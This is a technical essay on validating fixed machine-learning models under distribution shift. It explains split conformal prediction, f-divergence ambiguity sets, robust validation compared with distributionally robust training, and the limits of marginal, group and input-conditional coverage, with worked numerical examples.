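# Validating a Trained Model Under Distribution Shift, and How It Differs from Distributionally Robust Training

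## Prediction sets, held-out data and distribution shift

A supervised machine-learning model learns from labelled examples to predict a label y from an input x. For example, x might be a photograph and y the name of the object in it, or x might be a description of a house and y its price. Developers test the model on labelled examples not used in training, then rely on it for new inputs whose labels are not yet known. This is safe when both sets of examples come from the same distribution, but often they do not, such as when a hospital buys a new scanner or a shop opens in a second country. A difference between the data used to check a model and the data it is later applied to is called a distribution shift.

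There are two ways to prepare for a distribution shift. Distributionally robust training chooses the model parameters that minimise the worst average loss over a family of distributions. Robust validation leaves the model unchanged but replaces its single predicted label with a set of labels, large enough to contain the true one at a promised rate (say 90%) under every distribution in the family. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues developed this second approach in *Robust Validation* (2020), partly because they were dissatisfied with the first. They wrote that robustly trained models often seem to lose accuracy, may still fail under natural shifts, and come with few tools for checking them on new data. Their method modifies split conformal prediction, a standard method that assumes no shift occurs.

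### Training, calibration and test data

Suppose an analyst randomly splits 3,000 labelled examples into three sets. The analyst uses the training set to fit the model, the calibration set (sometimes called the validation set) to estimate how large the fitted model's errors tend to be, and the test set to stand in for future data. Calibration needs separate data because a model can fit its training examples very closely, or even memorise them, which makes its errors smaller on those examples than on new ones.

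The shuffle makes the examples exchangeable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines a sequence of random quantities as exchangeable if its joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite collection, such as a random split. Once the training pile is fixed, the remaining examples are in random order, so each was as likely to land in the test pile as in the calibration pile. This holds no matter how the analyst collected the 3,000 examples, because it depends only on the shuffle.

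The exchangeability assumption is also the weak point, because next year's data were not in the shuffled collection and may be distributed differently. Cauchois and colleagues describe random splitting as "artificially enforcing" exchangeability, and think it makes later performance look better than it will be.

### Scores and prediction sets

Turning a model's output into a set of labels requires a score s(x,y), a number computed from the fixed model that is large when the candidate label y fits the input x badly. In regression, where the model predicts a number μ(x), the usual score is the absolute error |y − μ(x)|. In classification, where the model gives each label a probability p(y|x), a common score is the negative log-probability, −log p(y|x).

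The prediction set contains every label whose score is at most some threshold t:

C(x) = { y : s(x,y) ≤ t }

Suppose a classifier assigns a photograph probabilities of 0.70 for "cat", 0.25 for "fox" and 0.05 for "dog". The scores, which are the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, are about 0.36, 1.39 and 3.00. A threshold of 1.5 gives the set {cat, fox}, and a threshold of 1 gives {cat}. If the score is the absolute error of a prediction μ(x), a threshold of t gives the interval from μ(x) − t to μ(x) + t.

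That interval has the same width for every input, which works poorly if some houses are much harder to price than others. Dividing the error by an estimate of the local noise gives intervals that widen where the model is less reliable. Angelopoulos and colleagues regard the choice of score as the most important decision in using the method, because a bad score makes the sets too large to be useful. The score affects only the size of the sets. Coverage, the probability that the prediction set contains the true label, depends on how one picks t.

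### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction picks t by counting. Angelopoulos and colleagues trace the method to a 2002 paper by Harris Papadopoulos and co-authors. The user first chooses a target coverage 1−α (90% when α = 0.1) and then proceeds as follows.

1. Fit the model on the training set, and fix the score.
2. Compute the score of the true label for each of the n calibration examples.
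3. Sort these n scores and take as threshold the k-th smallest, where k is (1−α)(n+1) rounded up to a whole number.
4. For each new input, return all labels whose score is at most the threshold.

With 99 calibration scores and α = 0.1, k is 0.9 × 100 = 90, and the threshold is the 90th smallest score.

To prove this, we use the score of a new example's true label. That score is unknown, but the prediction set contains the label exactly when the score is at most the threshold. Because the training data fixed the score function in advance, the new score and the calibration scores are exchangeable if the examples are. If we sort all n+1 scores from smallest to largest, breaking ties at random, the new score is therefore equally likely to take any of the n+1 places. If it takes one of the first k places, at most k−1 calibration scores lie below it, so it cannot exceed the k-th smallest calibration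 score, which is the threshold. The probability that it takes one of those places is k/(n+1), which is at least 1−α because k was rounded up.

In the example there are 100 places and the new score is safe in 90 of them. Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, gives k/(n+1) as the exact coverage probability, which here is 90/100. (Ties between scores can push it higher.)

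The "+1" counts the new example, and leaving it out slightly lowers coverage. With 100 calibration scores and α = 0.1, the 90th smallest score would give coverage of only 90/101, or 89.1%, so the rule uses the 91st. With very few scores, the required score may not exist. For n = 8, also with α = 0.1, the rule requires the ninth smallest of eight scores. The proof in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) handles this case by adding an infinite score to the list. The threshold is then infinite and the prediction set includes every possible label, which makes it valid but useless.

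Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that the coverage guarantee holds for small samples as well as large ones, even when the model is "an extremely poor fit". For example, if a model predicts a price of zero for every house, the score of each calibration house is its price, and the threshold is the 90th smallest of 99 prices. The interval runs from minus that amount to plus that amount. It covers 90% of new houses but gives a buyer no useful information. A more accurate model would reach the same coverage with smaller sets.

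The 90% is an average over the random draw of the calibration set and the new example. Coverage can be below 90% for some kinds of input or some calibration sets, and guaranteeing 90% for each of them is a stronger condition that is harder to obtain.

### Kinds of shift

P is the distribution of the calibration examples, and Q is the distribution of the examples the model receives in use. Both are joint distributions of inputs and labels, and they can differ in several ways.

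Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and labels does not. For example, a lender that expands into a younger population sees a different mix of applicants, but applicants with the same characteristics are as likely to repay as before. Under label shift, the labels change in frequency but the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same, as when influenza becomes more common in winter but produces its usual symptoms. Conditional shift, also known as concept shift, changes the relation between inputs and labels, as when the same house sells for a different price after interest rates move.

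Real shifts may not fit these categories. Cauchois and colleagues cite the statistician Michael Jordan's argument that pure covariate shifts are in practice no more plausible than general ones, especially when unobserved factors affect both input and label.

Even the mildest-looking of these changes can push coverage below the promised level. Suppose the model does better on one group of inputs, A, than on the other, B, so that a threshold covers 95% of examples from A and 70% of those from B. If the calibration data are 80% A and 20% B, overall coverage is the promised 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90. If the mix in use is 60% A and 40% B, coverage drops to 0.85, even though the model and the behaviour of each group are unchanged. At 20% A and 80% B, it is 0.75. The rank argument fails because the new score is no longer equally likely to take any place in the sorted list; it is more likely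 to land near the top.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, when the shift is known, coverage can be restored by weighting each calibration score by the ratio of its example's probability under Q to its probability under P, and taking a quantile of the weighted scores. They consider it feasible to estimate this ratio mainly for covariate shift, where it depends only on the input, and label shift, where it depends only on the label. Cauchois and colleagues add that even under covariate shift, the ratio is challenging to estimate for high-dimensional inputs. It cannot be estimated for data that do not exist yet, because there are no examples to estimate it from.

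### What happened when researchers rebuilt two test sets

Even careful data collection can leave a non-negligible distribution shift. The best-known evidence comes from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019), which tested a decade's worth of published models on new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two of the most widely used benchmarks in image recognition. CIFAR-10 consists of small images in ten classes, and the standard version of ImageNet consists of photographs in a thousand. Recht and colleagues collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, using each benchmark's original image source and labelling instructions. For ImageNet, the source was the photo-sharing site Flickr, and they chose photographs with upload dates similar to those of the originals.

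Every model's accuracy fell, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best CIFAR-10 model went from 98.4% to 95.5%, which nearly tripled its error rate. The best ImageNet model went from 82.9% to 72.2%.

Chance cannot explain this drop, since 10,000 images are enough to measure accuracy to within about one point. The evidence also counts against overuse of the old test sets, which researchers had tuned models against for years. If that tuning had inflated the scores, the most recent models should have lost the most accuracy, but Recht and colleagues found the reverse. The ranking of models hardly changed, and each extra point of accuracy on the old set went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set. Recht and colleagues could not rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's new score by the same amount,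 but their leading explanation was a difference in distribution.

They also showed that a small change in how test images are selected can produce a distribution shift. For each image they recorded the selection frequency, the share of crowd workers who agreed that it showed the given class. They drew three test sets from one pool of Flickr images. Average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on the set that matched the original's selection frequencies and by 3.2 points on a set limited to images that at least 70% of workers had selected. It rose by 2.1 points on a set of the most often selected images. The researchers checked all three sets by hand and, as far as they could tell, the photographs were correctly labelled.

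Later work has disputed what the ImageNet drop means. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that matching new images to the originals by selection frequency had introduced a bias. Selection frequencies measured with about ten workers per image are noisy. ImageNet's images had already passed a quality filter and the raw Flickr images had not, so a high measured frequency was more likely to be due to chance for a Flickr image. Matching on measured frequency therefore let harder images into the new set. When Engstrom and colleagues measured again with 40 workers per image, average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for the bias, about 3.6 of the 11.7 points they had set out to explain remained unexplained. Much of the drop thus reflects a real shift towards harder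 images in the new set.

Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, went further and attributed much of the drop to how researchers score answers. Many photographs show several objects, but the benchmark accepts only one label. Across 315 models, they found drops of roughly 6 to 14 points under the usual scoring. When they counted any valid label as correct, the drops fell to between 0 and 11 points, and 78 models lost less than one point.

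There is reason to discount this result somewhat, because the lists of valid labels came from two different annotation projects. They found more than one valid label in about 48% of the new images but only about 16% of the original ones. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) have since relabelled all 50,000 original images and put that second figure at 33.3%. If the older list missed that many valid labels, predictions on the new images were graded more leniently than those on the original ones, which made the gap look smaller than it is.

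Volkov and colleagues also judge about 12% of the original labels plainly wrong. They estimate that in the new set, at least 436 of the 6,801 images on which two strong models agreed are mislabelled. This estimate assumes that the models are equally reliable on both sets, which would not hold under a distribution shift.

Robust validation does not require settling much of this dispute, because whether the model caused the drop is a separate question from whether the two distributions differ. The calibration score depends on the label recorded in the dataset, and a blurry subject, a second object in the frame and a labelling mistake all tend to raise it. Under any of these explanations, a threshold set on the old images is likely to be too low for the new ones. The rebuilt sets are therefore a natural test of the method, and Cauchois and colleagues used them for that purpose.

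### Measuring the size of a shift

If nobody can say in advance what form a shift will take, one can still assume a limit on its size. That requires a measure of how far Q lies from P, and the usual choice in this field is an f-divergence. For each possible outcome z, take the ratio of its new probability to its old one. A ratio of 1 means no change. Pass the ratio through a convex function f that equals zero at 1, and average the results under the old distribution:

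D_f(Q‖P) = Σ P(z) · f( Q(z) / P(z) )

For continuous outcomes an integral replaces the sum. The result is never negative, and it is zero when the two distributions agree. Different functions f give different divergences. The choice f(t) = t log t gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence familiar from information theory, and f(t) = ½(t−1)² gives the chi-square divergence. (Some authors drop the ½, which doubles every value.)

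The two groups above serve as an example with two outcomes. P gives A and B probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and Q gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The ratios are 0.75 for A and 2 for B. The chi-square function turns these into ½ × 0.0625 = 0.03125 and ½ × 1 = 0.5. The average under P is

0.8 × 0.03125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.025 + 0.1 = 0.125

Most of the total comes from B, the group whose share doubled. The larger shift, to 20% A and 80% B, has a divergence of 1.125. The divergence also depends on the direction of the shift. Going from the 60/40 mix back to the 80/20 mix gives about 0.083, not 0.125. If Q gives positive probability to something that has zero probability under P, such as a class of object absent from the calibration distribution, the chi-square divergence is infinite.

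With such a measure, we can make an assumption about future data without specifying their exact distribution. For a chosen radius ρ, the ambiguity set contains every distribution Q with D_f(Q‖P) ≤ ρ, and we assume the future distribution is one of them. With ρ = 0.125, the set includes the shift from 80/20 to 60/40, which lowered coverage by five points. It also includes shifts that move probability directly onto the examples whose true labels the prediction set misses, regardless of group, and these lower coverage more.

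## Training a robust model and certifying a fixed one

Robust training and robust validation both guard against the worst distribution in an ambiguity set. Validation produces a certificate, which is a proven statement about an existing model.

### The two problems

Training requires a loss ℓ(θ; x, y), a number that measures how badly a model with parameters θ predicts the label y from the input x. The standard method, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), chooses the parameters with the lowest average loss on the training data. If those data come from P, ERM approximately solves

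min over θ of E_P[ ℓ(θ; X, Y) ]

where E_P is the average under P. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) replaces that average with the highest one that any distribution Q in the ambiguity set can produce:

min over θ of sup over Q of E_Q[ ℓ(θ; X, Y) ]

("Sup" is short for supremum, which here amounts to the maximum.)

*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2018) describes DRO as a game between a learner and an adversary. The learner chooses parameters θ. The adversary then gives each of the N training examples a weight r_i, and the learner's objective is to minimize the weighted average loss, (1/N) Σ r_i ℓ_i(θ). The weights cannot be negative and must average 1. If the ambiguity set is an f-divergence ball, the average of f(r_i) must also stay within the radius. The adversary puts the most weight on the examples with the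 largest losses, so the learner benefits from reducing those losses even if the others grow a little. Hu and colleagues prove that, in classification, the game can still end with the same classifier as ERM.

Certification begins once training is over. The analyst looks for

the smallest t such that Q( s(X,Y) ≤ t ) ≥ 1−α for every Q in the ambiguity set

Coverage must be at least 1−α under every Q. For a single Q, the smallest threshold t that achieves this is the (1−α)-quantile of the score under Q, the lowest value that the score is at or below with probability at least 1−α. A threshold that works for every Q must be at least as large as the largest of these quantiles, called the worst-case quantile. Cauchois and colleagues show that, for f-divergence balls, the worst-case quantile equals a quantile of the score under P at a level higher than 1−α.

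Certification thus does not minimise over θ, and it takes the worst case of a quantile, whereas DRO takes the worst case of an average.

| | DRO training | Certification |
|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed | The loss, the type of model and the ambiguity set | The trained model, its score, the target coverage and the ambiguity set |
| What the analyst chooses | The parameters θ, often millions of numbers | One number, the threshold t |
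| Which data the analyst uses | Training data | Calibration data that played no part in training |
| What comes out | A model and its worst-case average loss | A prediction set for each input, with guaranteed coverage |
| What failure looks like | The model is less accurate when no shift occurs, or makes large errors under a shift with no warning to the user | The sets are too large to be useful, or the shift is larger than assumed and coverage falls below the target |

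### Two models facing the same shift

Suppose an analyst is choosing between two models, model A and model C, that predict house prices. The absolute error, in thousands of dollars, is both the loss and the score. Model A errs by 1 on 90% of houses and by 6 on the other 10%. Model C errs by 1.7 on 90% and by 2.1 on the other 10%. The analyst assumes that a shift can at most double the weight of any cases, so houses that make up 10% of the data now can make up at most 20% later.

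| | Model A | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error without a shift | 1.5 | 1.74 |
| Worst-case mean error | 2.0 | 1.78 |
| Half-width of the ordinary 90% interval | 1 | 1.7 |
| Worst-case coverage of that interval | 80% | 80% |
| Half-width of the certified 90% interval | 6 | 2.1 |

Without a shift, the mean errors are 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.5 for A and 0.9 × 1.7 + 0.1 × 2.1 = 1.74 for C, so ERM picks A. The worst shift doubles the share of the larger errors, which raises the means to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.0 for A and 0.8 × 1.7 + 0.2 × 2.1 = 1.78 for C, so DRO picks C.

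The worst-case means also follow from a general identity for limits of this kind, given in the tutorial *Robustness and Optimization* (Duchi, 2020). With a limit of 2, the worst-case mean is the average over the worst half of cases, a quantity called conditional value-at-risk in finance. In A's worst half, one case in five has an error of 6 and the rest have an error of 1, so the average is again 2.0.

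We assume enough calibration data that sampling error is negligible. Exactly 90% of A's errors are at most 1, so split conformal prediction gives A's intervals a half-width of 1. By the same reasoning, C's intervals have a half-width of 1.7. Both models' intervals miss 10% of houses, and the worst shift doubles that to 20%.

To keep misses at or below 10% after any permitted shift, an interval must miss at most 5% of houses before the shift. The smallest half-widths that achieve this are 6 for A and 2.1 for C. These intervals contain every price, more than the analyst asked for, because each model's errors take only two values.

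C's ordinary interval drops to 80% coverage, just as A's does, because the rule that sets its width still assumes no shift. Choosing C with DRO therefore did not produce a valid interval. Robust training was also unnecessary for validity, since A has a valid interval too. C's benefit is a certified interval about a third as wide as A's.

That benefit is not guaranteed, because DRO compares averages. Suppose a shift can raise the weight of any cases by at most 20%. The larger errors then make up at most 12% of cases, the worst-case means are 1.6 for A and about 1.75 for C, and DRO picks A. The ordinary intervals can still fall to 88% coverage, so the certified half-widths remain 6 and 2.1. In this case DRO has picked the model with the wider certified interval. (The jump from 1 to 6 is abrupt because the errors take only two values. Errors that varied smoothly would make it gradual.)

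### The case for validating

Cauchois and colleagues describe their focus as "exclusively on validating our predictive model, not changing it". They justify this partly with the complaints about robust training mentioned in the previous section, which the example helps us judge.

The first complaint is that choosing C over A raises the mean error from 1.5 to 1.74, or 16%, if no shift occurs. Certifying A leaves its point predictions unchanged but widens the interval around each one. Whether that is better depends on the use. A buyer who needs only a single estimate loses nothing, but one who relies on the interval may find ±6 much less useful than ±2.1.

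The second complaint, that robust models may fail under natural shifts, also applies in part to certification. The guarantee covers only distributions in the ambiguity set, and a natural shift can fall outside that set, just as it can in robust training. Certification does, however, give a specific coverage rate for a specific family of shifts.

Cauchois and colleagues also argue that a model should give users valid estimates of its own confidence, and not "simply predictions that may or may not be robust". Research on DRO in statistical learning has instead concentrated on better ways to fit a model. A robustly trained classifier still returns one label per photograph, and a user can't tell from that label whether the photograph is hard to classify. A prediction set that contains four labels at least shows that the model is uncertain.

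I think the most practical argument for certification is that it works with any kind of model. DRO requires the training data and the ability to retrain, whereas certification requires only the scores of the calibration examples, so a hospital could certify a model it bought and cannot inspect. Working with scores also simplifies the mathematics. A shift in photographs and their labels may involve thousands of dimensions, but it affects coverage only through the distribution of a single number, the score. By the data processing inequality, the f-divergence between the old and new score distributions is never larger than the f-divergence between the old and new distributions of examples, so a radius large enough for the examples is also large enough for the scores.

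### The DRO optimum as a certificate

The remaining complaint is that robust models come with few tools for checking them on new data. DRO arguably provides one, because solving the DRO problem gives both a model and an upper bound on its average loss under every distribution in the ambiguity set. For model C, this bound is 1.78.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, call the DRO optimum a "certificate". They study decisions with uncertain costs, such as how to divide money among investments. Their ambiguity set is a ball around the training sample in Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. They choose the radius so that, with probability 1−β, the ball contains the distribution that generated the sample. When it does, the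 true expected cost of the chosen decision is at most the worst-case expected cost in the ball, which is the DRO optimum.

This guarantee addresses a different risk, the error that comes from having a finite sample. The radius shrinks to zero as the sample grows, and it does not account for a later change in the distribution unless the analyst enlarges it for that purpose. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn also warn that the radius from their theorem is too conservative in practice. They recommend choosing it by bootstrapping or cross-validation on the available data, but the theorem's guarantee does not cover a radius chosen that way.

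The same argument fails for balls in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn point out that such a ball around a finite sample never contains a continuous distribution, so it cannot contain the true one if that is continuous. The optimum can still be informative in large samples. For a broad class of f-divergences, Duchi gives an approximation that applies when the radius is ρ/n for a sample of size n:

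worst-case average loss ≈ average loss + √( (ρ/n) × variance of the loss )

The right-hand side has the form of an upper confidence limit for the average loss. Here too the extra term disappears as n grows, so it reflects sampling error rather than distribution shift.

### What Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi certify

*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) provides a certificate that does allow for shifts. It concerns small changes to inputs, such as alterations to a photograph that a person would not notice but that make a neural network misclassify it. John Duchi also co-wrote the later *Robust Validation*.

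An example z consists of an input and a label, and c(z, z₀) is the cost of changing z₀ into z. In their experiments, this cost is the squared distance between the two inputs if the labels match and infinite if they differ, so the adversary can alter inputs but not labels. The ambiguity set contains every distribution reachable from P at an average cost of at most ρ.

The exact DRO problem over this set is intractable for deep networks, so Sinha and colleagues charge the adversary a price γ per unit of cost and replace the ordinary loss with

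φ_γ(θ; z₀) = sup over z of { ℓ(θ; z) − γ c(z, z₀) }

This is the maximum, over all the ways the adversary can alter z₀, of the loss minus a penalty for the alteration. Training alternates between finding the altered example that attains this maximum and adjusting θ to reduce the loss on it. It takes five to ten times as long as ordinary training.

The certificate follows from the definition of φ_γ. Because φ_γ is a maximum, ℓ(θ; z) ≤ φ_γ(θ; z₀) + γ c(z, z₀) for every original example z₀ and every altered version z. Averaging both sides over all the changes that turn P into Q gives

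E_Q[ ℓ(θ; Z) ] ≤ E_P[ φ_γ(θ; Z) ] + γρ

since the average cost of those changes is at most ρ. The analyst does not know P, so Sinha and colleagues use the average of φ_γ over the n training examples and add an error term ε_n. If the loss is bounded, then with high probability

sup over Q of E_Q[ ℓ(θ; Z) ] ≤ γρ + (1/n) Σ φ_γ(θ; Z_i) + ε_n

A simple case shows how the first two terms work. Suppose an example is a single number z and its loss is z itself, so the adversary tries to make the numbers larger. With γ = 10, the adversary's best change is to add 0.05 to every number. This raises the loss by 0.05 and incurs a penalty of 10 × 0.05² = 0.025, so φ_γ exceeds the original loss by 0.025. The average squared change is 0.05² = 0.0025. For ρ = 0.0025, the bound exceeds the original average loss by 0.025 + 0.025 = 0.05, which is exactly the most the adversary can add. For ρ = 0.01, the adversary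 can add 0.1, but the bound with the same γ allows for 0.125, so it is still valid but no longer tight. Similarly, the certificate of Sinha and colleagues is tightest at the radius that corresponds to the γ used in training.

The inequality holds for all parameters θ at once, so it applies to a model trained by ERM as well as to one trained by DRO. This weakens the objection that the certificate comes from robust training, which lowers the bound but is not needed for it to hold.

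The term ε_n is large because it covers all parameters at once. For a model with d parameters and n training examples, it grows roughly as √(d/n), so the full bound is of little use for a network with many more parameters than training examples. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may be too large for security-critical applications. They compared the certificate with worst-case losses on test data, using a synthetic dataset and the MNIST images of handwritten digits. The certificate was above those losses, and close to them near the radius achieved in training. This is good evidence for the first two terms, but it doesn't test the complete bound because the comparison left out ε_n.

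They also offer a version without ε_n, computed from test examples. It bounds the average loss under every distribution near the test sample, but guarantees nothing about the population the sample came from.

Both versions require the true maximum in φ_γ. If the loss is smooth and γ is large enough, there is a single peak, and a standard search finds it. Networks built from ReLUs, a common component whose output has a kink, are not smooth. Finding the maximum for them is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. A search that stops at a lower peak underestimates φ_γ, and the resulting upper bound may be too low. In the MNIST experiment, which used a smooth network, the single-peak condition held for 98% of the training examples.

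### Why a bound on expected loss is not coverage

All these certificates bound an average, whereas coverage is the probability that an error stays below a threshold. For Model C, DRO certifies that the mean error is at most 1.78 under every permitted shift. An interval with a half-width of 1.78 would contain the prices with errors of 1.7 but miss those with errors of 2.1, so its coverage could fall to 80%.

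A bound on the mean error also implies a bound on coverage, but a loose one. By Markov's inequality, if a non-negative error has a mean of at most 1.78, the probability that it reaches t is at most 1.78/t. This bound is 10% when t is 17.8, so an interval of ±17.8 has at least 90% coverage. That interval is more than eight times as wide as the ±2.1 interval obtained by certifying coverage directly.

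Coverage does not limit the average loss. Model A's ordinary interval of ±1 covers 90% of houses without a shift. It would still cover 90% if the other 10% had errors of 6,000 instead of 6, but the mean error would rise from 1.5 to 600.9. A lender who bears the full cost of every error should care about the mean, while a buyer who wants a range that contains the price needs coverage.

The two kinds of guarantee coincide when the loss is 1 if the prediction set misses the true label and 0 otherwise. The expected loss is then the probability of a miss, so a worst-case bound of α on it certifies coverage of at least 1 − α. The method of Sinha and colleagues needs a smooth loss, so it does not handle this one, which jumps from 0 to 1. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn handle some losses of this kind. When linear inequalities describe the event and the distance is suitably chosen, they compute the worst-case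 probability by solving a linear program.

The mathematics of DRO can therefore certify coverage when applied to the right quantity. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the scores of a fixed model, with no robust training. The paper compares conformal prediction, which raises the threshold by moving to a higher quantile of the calibration scores, with its DRO method, which keeps the same quantile and adds a fixed amount to its value.

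Even without a shift, the second way needs stronger assumptions. To prove that the added amount covers sampling error, Long and colleagues need a lower limit on the probability density of the scores, which is usually unknown. An analyst who tunes the amount by trial instead loses the guarantee. They recommend conformal prediction as the default when calibration and test data come from the same distribution.

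The two corrections protect against different shifts, so the choice between them can reverse the ranking of the models. Under a limit on reweighting, the certified half-width was 6 for A and 2.1 for C. Suppose instead that the weights stay the same but any error may grow by up to 0.5. Adding 0.5 to the ordinary half-widths then restores the guarantee, giving certified intervals of ±1.5 for A and ±2.2 for C.

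## What validity and robustness mean for a prediction set

Statisticians call a prediction set valid when its coverage reaches the target, but they use the word for several guarantees of very different strength. A guarantee of 90% coverage is incomplete unless it specifies what the 90% is averaged over.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, illustrate the difference with a doctor who uses a new patient's age, family history and symptoms to predict that a drug will lower the patient's blood pressure by 10 to 15 mmHg. Other patients get other ranges, and the doctor wants the ranges to be right 95% of the time.

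### Marginal coverage

The weakest promise is marginal coverage:

P( Y ∈ C(X) ) ≥ 1−α

Split conformal prediction guarantees this, with the probability taken over the draws of both the calibration set and the new patient.

If 5% of the doctor's patients are under 25, the ranges could be wrong for all of them and right for everyone else, and marginal coverage would still be 95%. Barber and colleagues remark that a precise range for one patient does not help another whose range is wrong.

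### Coverage for the calibration set in hand

A clinic usually draws one calibration set and keeps the resulting threshold for years. That threshold has a fixed coverage, which the clinic does not know and which would have been different with other calibration patients. Marginal coverage constrains only the average coverage over all the calibration sets the clinic might have drawn.

Angelopoulos and colleagues describe how the coverage of split conformal prediction varies across calibration sets. If the examples are independent draws, the scores have no ties and (1−α)(n+1) is a whole number, coverage follows a Beta distribution with mean 1−α and variance α(1−α)/(n+2), where n is the number of calibration scores. For 99 scores and a 90% target, the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points. About 46% of calibration sets then give coverage below 90%, and about 6% give coverage below 85%.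 With 999 scores, the standard deviation falls below 1 percentage point.

A clinic that wants more than a good average can ask for calibration-conditional coverage, which Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, formalised with two probabilities:

P( the coverage of the threshold is at least 1−α ) ≥ 1−β

The outer probability is taken over calibration sets, so β is the accepted risk of drawing a misleading one. This risk cannot be zero. Long and colleagues point out that a finite sample does not determine how much probability lies beyond its largest score, so any finite threshold will be too low for some distribution.

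The remedy is to use a higher calibration score as the threshold, which requires enough scores. Suppose the target is 95% coverage with 95% confidence. The most cautious finite threshold is the largest calibration score. It gives less than 95% coverage only if all n scores lie below the true 95% quantile, which has probability 0.95ⁿ for continuous scores. This probability is 5.1% for n = 58 and 4.8% for n = 59, so the clinic needs at least 59 calibration patients.

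That calculation uses the exact binomial distribution. Many papers instead use Hoeffding's inequality because it gives a simple formula, which raises the quantile level by √(ln(1/β)/(2n)). Long and colleagues calculate that this method needs 639 calibration points for a finite threshold. A third method, based on Bernstein's inequality, needs 343. The table compares their figures for 95% confidence with the minimum for ordinary split conformal prediction, which follows from its counting rule.

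| Target coverage | Marginal coverage only | Exact binomial | Bernstein | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 29 | 172 | 170 |
| 95% | 19 | 59 | 343 | 639 |
| 99% | 99 | 299 | 1,712 | 15,178 |

Hoeffding's inequality requires more samples than necessary at high coverage targets because it doesn't account for how little the number of misses varies when misses are rare. Its sample requirement grows roughly as 1/α², while the exact requirement grows as 1/α.

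These are only the minimum sizes for a finite threshold. With 59 scores, the threshold is the largest score, which covers 59/60, or 98.3%, of new cases on average, so the sets are wider than they need to be. More data reduces this excess coverage. With 999 scores and a 95% target, split conformal prediction uses the 950th smallest score as its threshold, the exact method uses the 961st, and Hoeffding's method uses the 989th.

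Exchangeability is enough to guarantee marginal coverage, but Angelopoulos and colleagues note that the calibration-conditional guarantee requires the stronger assumption of independent draws.

### Coverage within named groups

Neither promise helps the patients under 25. For them the doctor needs group-conditional coverage, which holds separately for each group G on a list fixed in advance:

P( Y ∈ C(X) | X ∈ G ) ≥ 1−α for every G on the list

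When the groups do not overlap, the analyst can easily achieve this by computing a separate threshold for each group from that group's calibration scores. The ranking argument behind split conformal prediction then applies within each group.

Vovk tried a version of this on 4,601 emails, grouped by true label as spam or ordinary email. Each run used 999 messages for calibration and 1,000 for testing, with a coverage target of 95%. Over eight random splits, a single threshold missed the true label for 5.8% of messages on average, close to the intended 5%, but it missed 9.1% of spam and only 3.6% of ordinary email. Using a separate threshold for each group brought these rates to 5.2% and 5.1%, but the share of messages with uninformative prediction sets, containing both labels, rose from 0.4% to 1.2%.

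Each group also needs enough calibration data of its own. Vovk suggests keeping a typical group above about 100 examples. The guarantee covers only the listed groups, so ranges that contain the true value for 95% of patients under 25 may do so for only half of those who also have kidney disease.

### Why coverage at every input is out of reach

The natural end of this road is input-conditional coverage, in which every patient is a group of one:

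P( Y ∈ C(X) | X = x ) ≥ 1−α for every x

Strictly, the guarantee must hold for all x outside a set of probability zero. Most patients would take the doctor's 95% to mean this. If inputs take only a few distinct values, a separate threshold for each value achieves it. If inputs vary continuously, so that no exact value recurs, no method can achieve it for all distributions and still return informative sets.

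Barber and colleagues, who credit the result to Vovk and to Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, explain that without further assumptions we cannot rule out a sudden jump in the distribution at exactly x. Angelopoulos and colleagues turn this into a short proof. They start with any patient description x and any outcome y, however absurd, such as a drop of 500 mmHg. They then define a population P′ that matches the real population P except that one case in a billion is exactly the pair (x, y). In P′, a patient with description x is certain to have outcome y, because P produces that exact description with probability zero. A method with 95% input-conditional coverage under every distribution must therefore include y in the set for x at least 95% of the time when its data come from P′.

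But a sample of 1,000 patients from P′ contains the odd case with a probability of at most one in a million, and otherwise it looks just like a sample from P. So on data from P, the method must also include y with a probability of at least 95% minus one in a million. Making the odd case rarer shrinks that one-in-a-million gap toward zero. Since y was arbitrary, the set for x must contain each conceivable outcome with a probability of at least 95%.

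For numerical labels, this makes the expected length of the set infinite. For classification, Vovk shows that the expected size is at least 1−α times the number of labels, or 900 of 1,000 labels for a 90% target. The result applies to every P with continuous inputs, including smooth and simple ones. A method cannot give short ranges for ordinary populations and wide ranges only for strange ones, because it has no way to distinguish them.

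Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker guarantee of 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of patients, with no list of subgroups fixed in advance. A crude way to get it is to aim for marginal coverage of 99.5%. Even if all the misses fall in one such subgroup, they are 0.5% of all patients and so at most 5% of that subgroup. Their main theorem is that no distribution-free method does essentially better.

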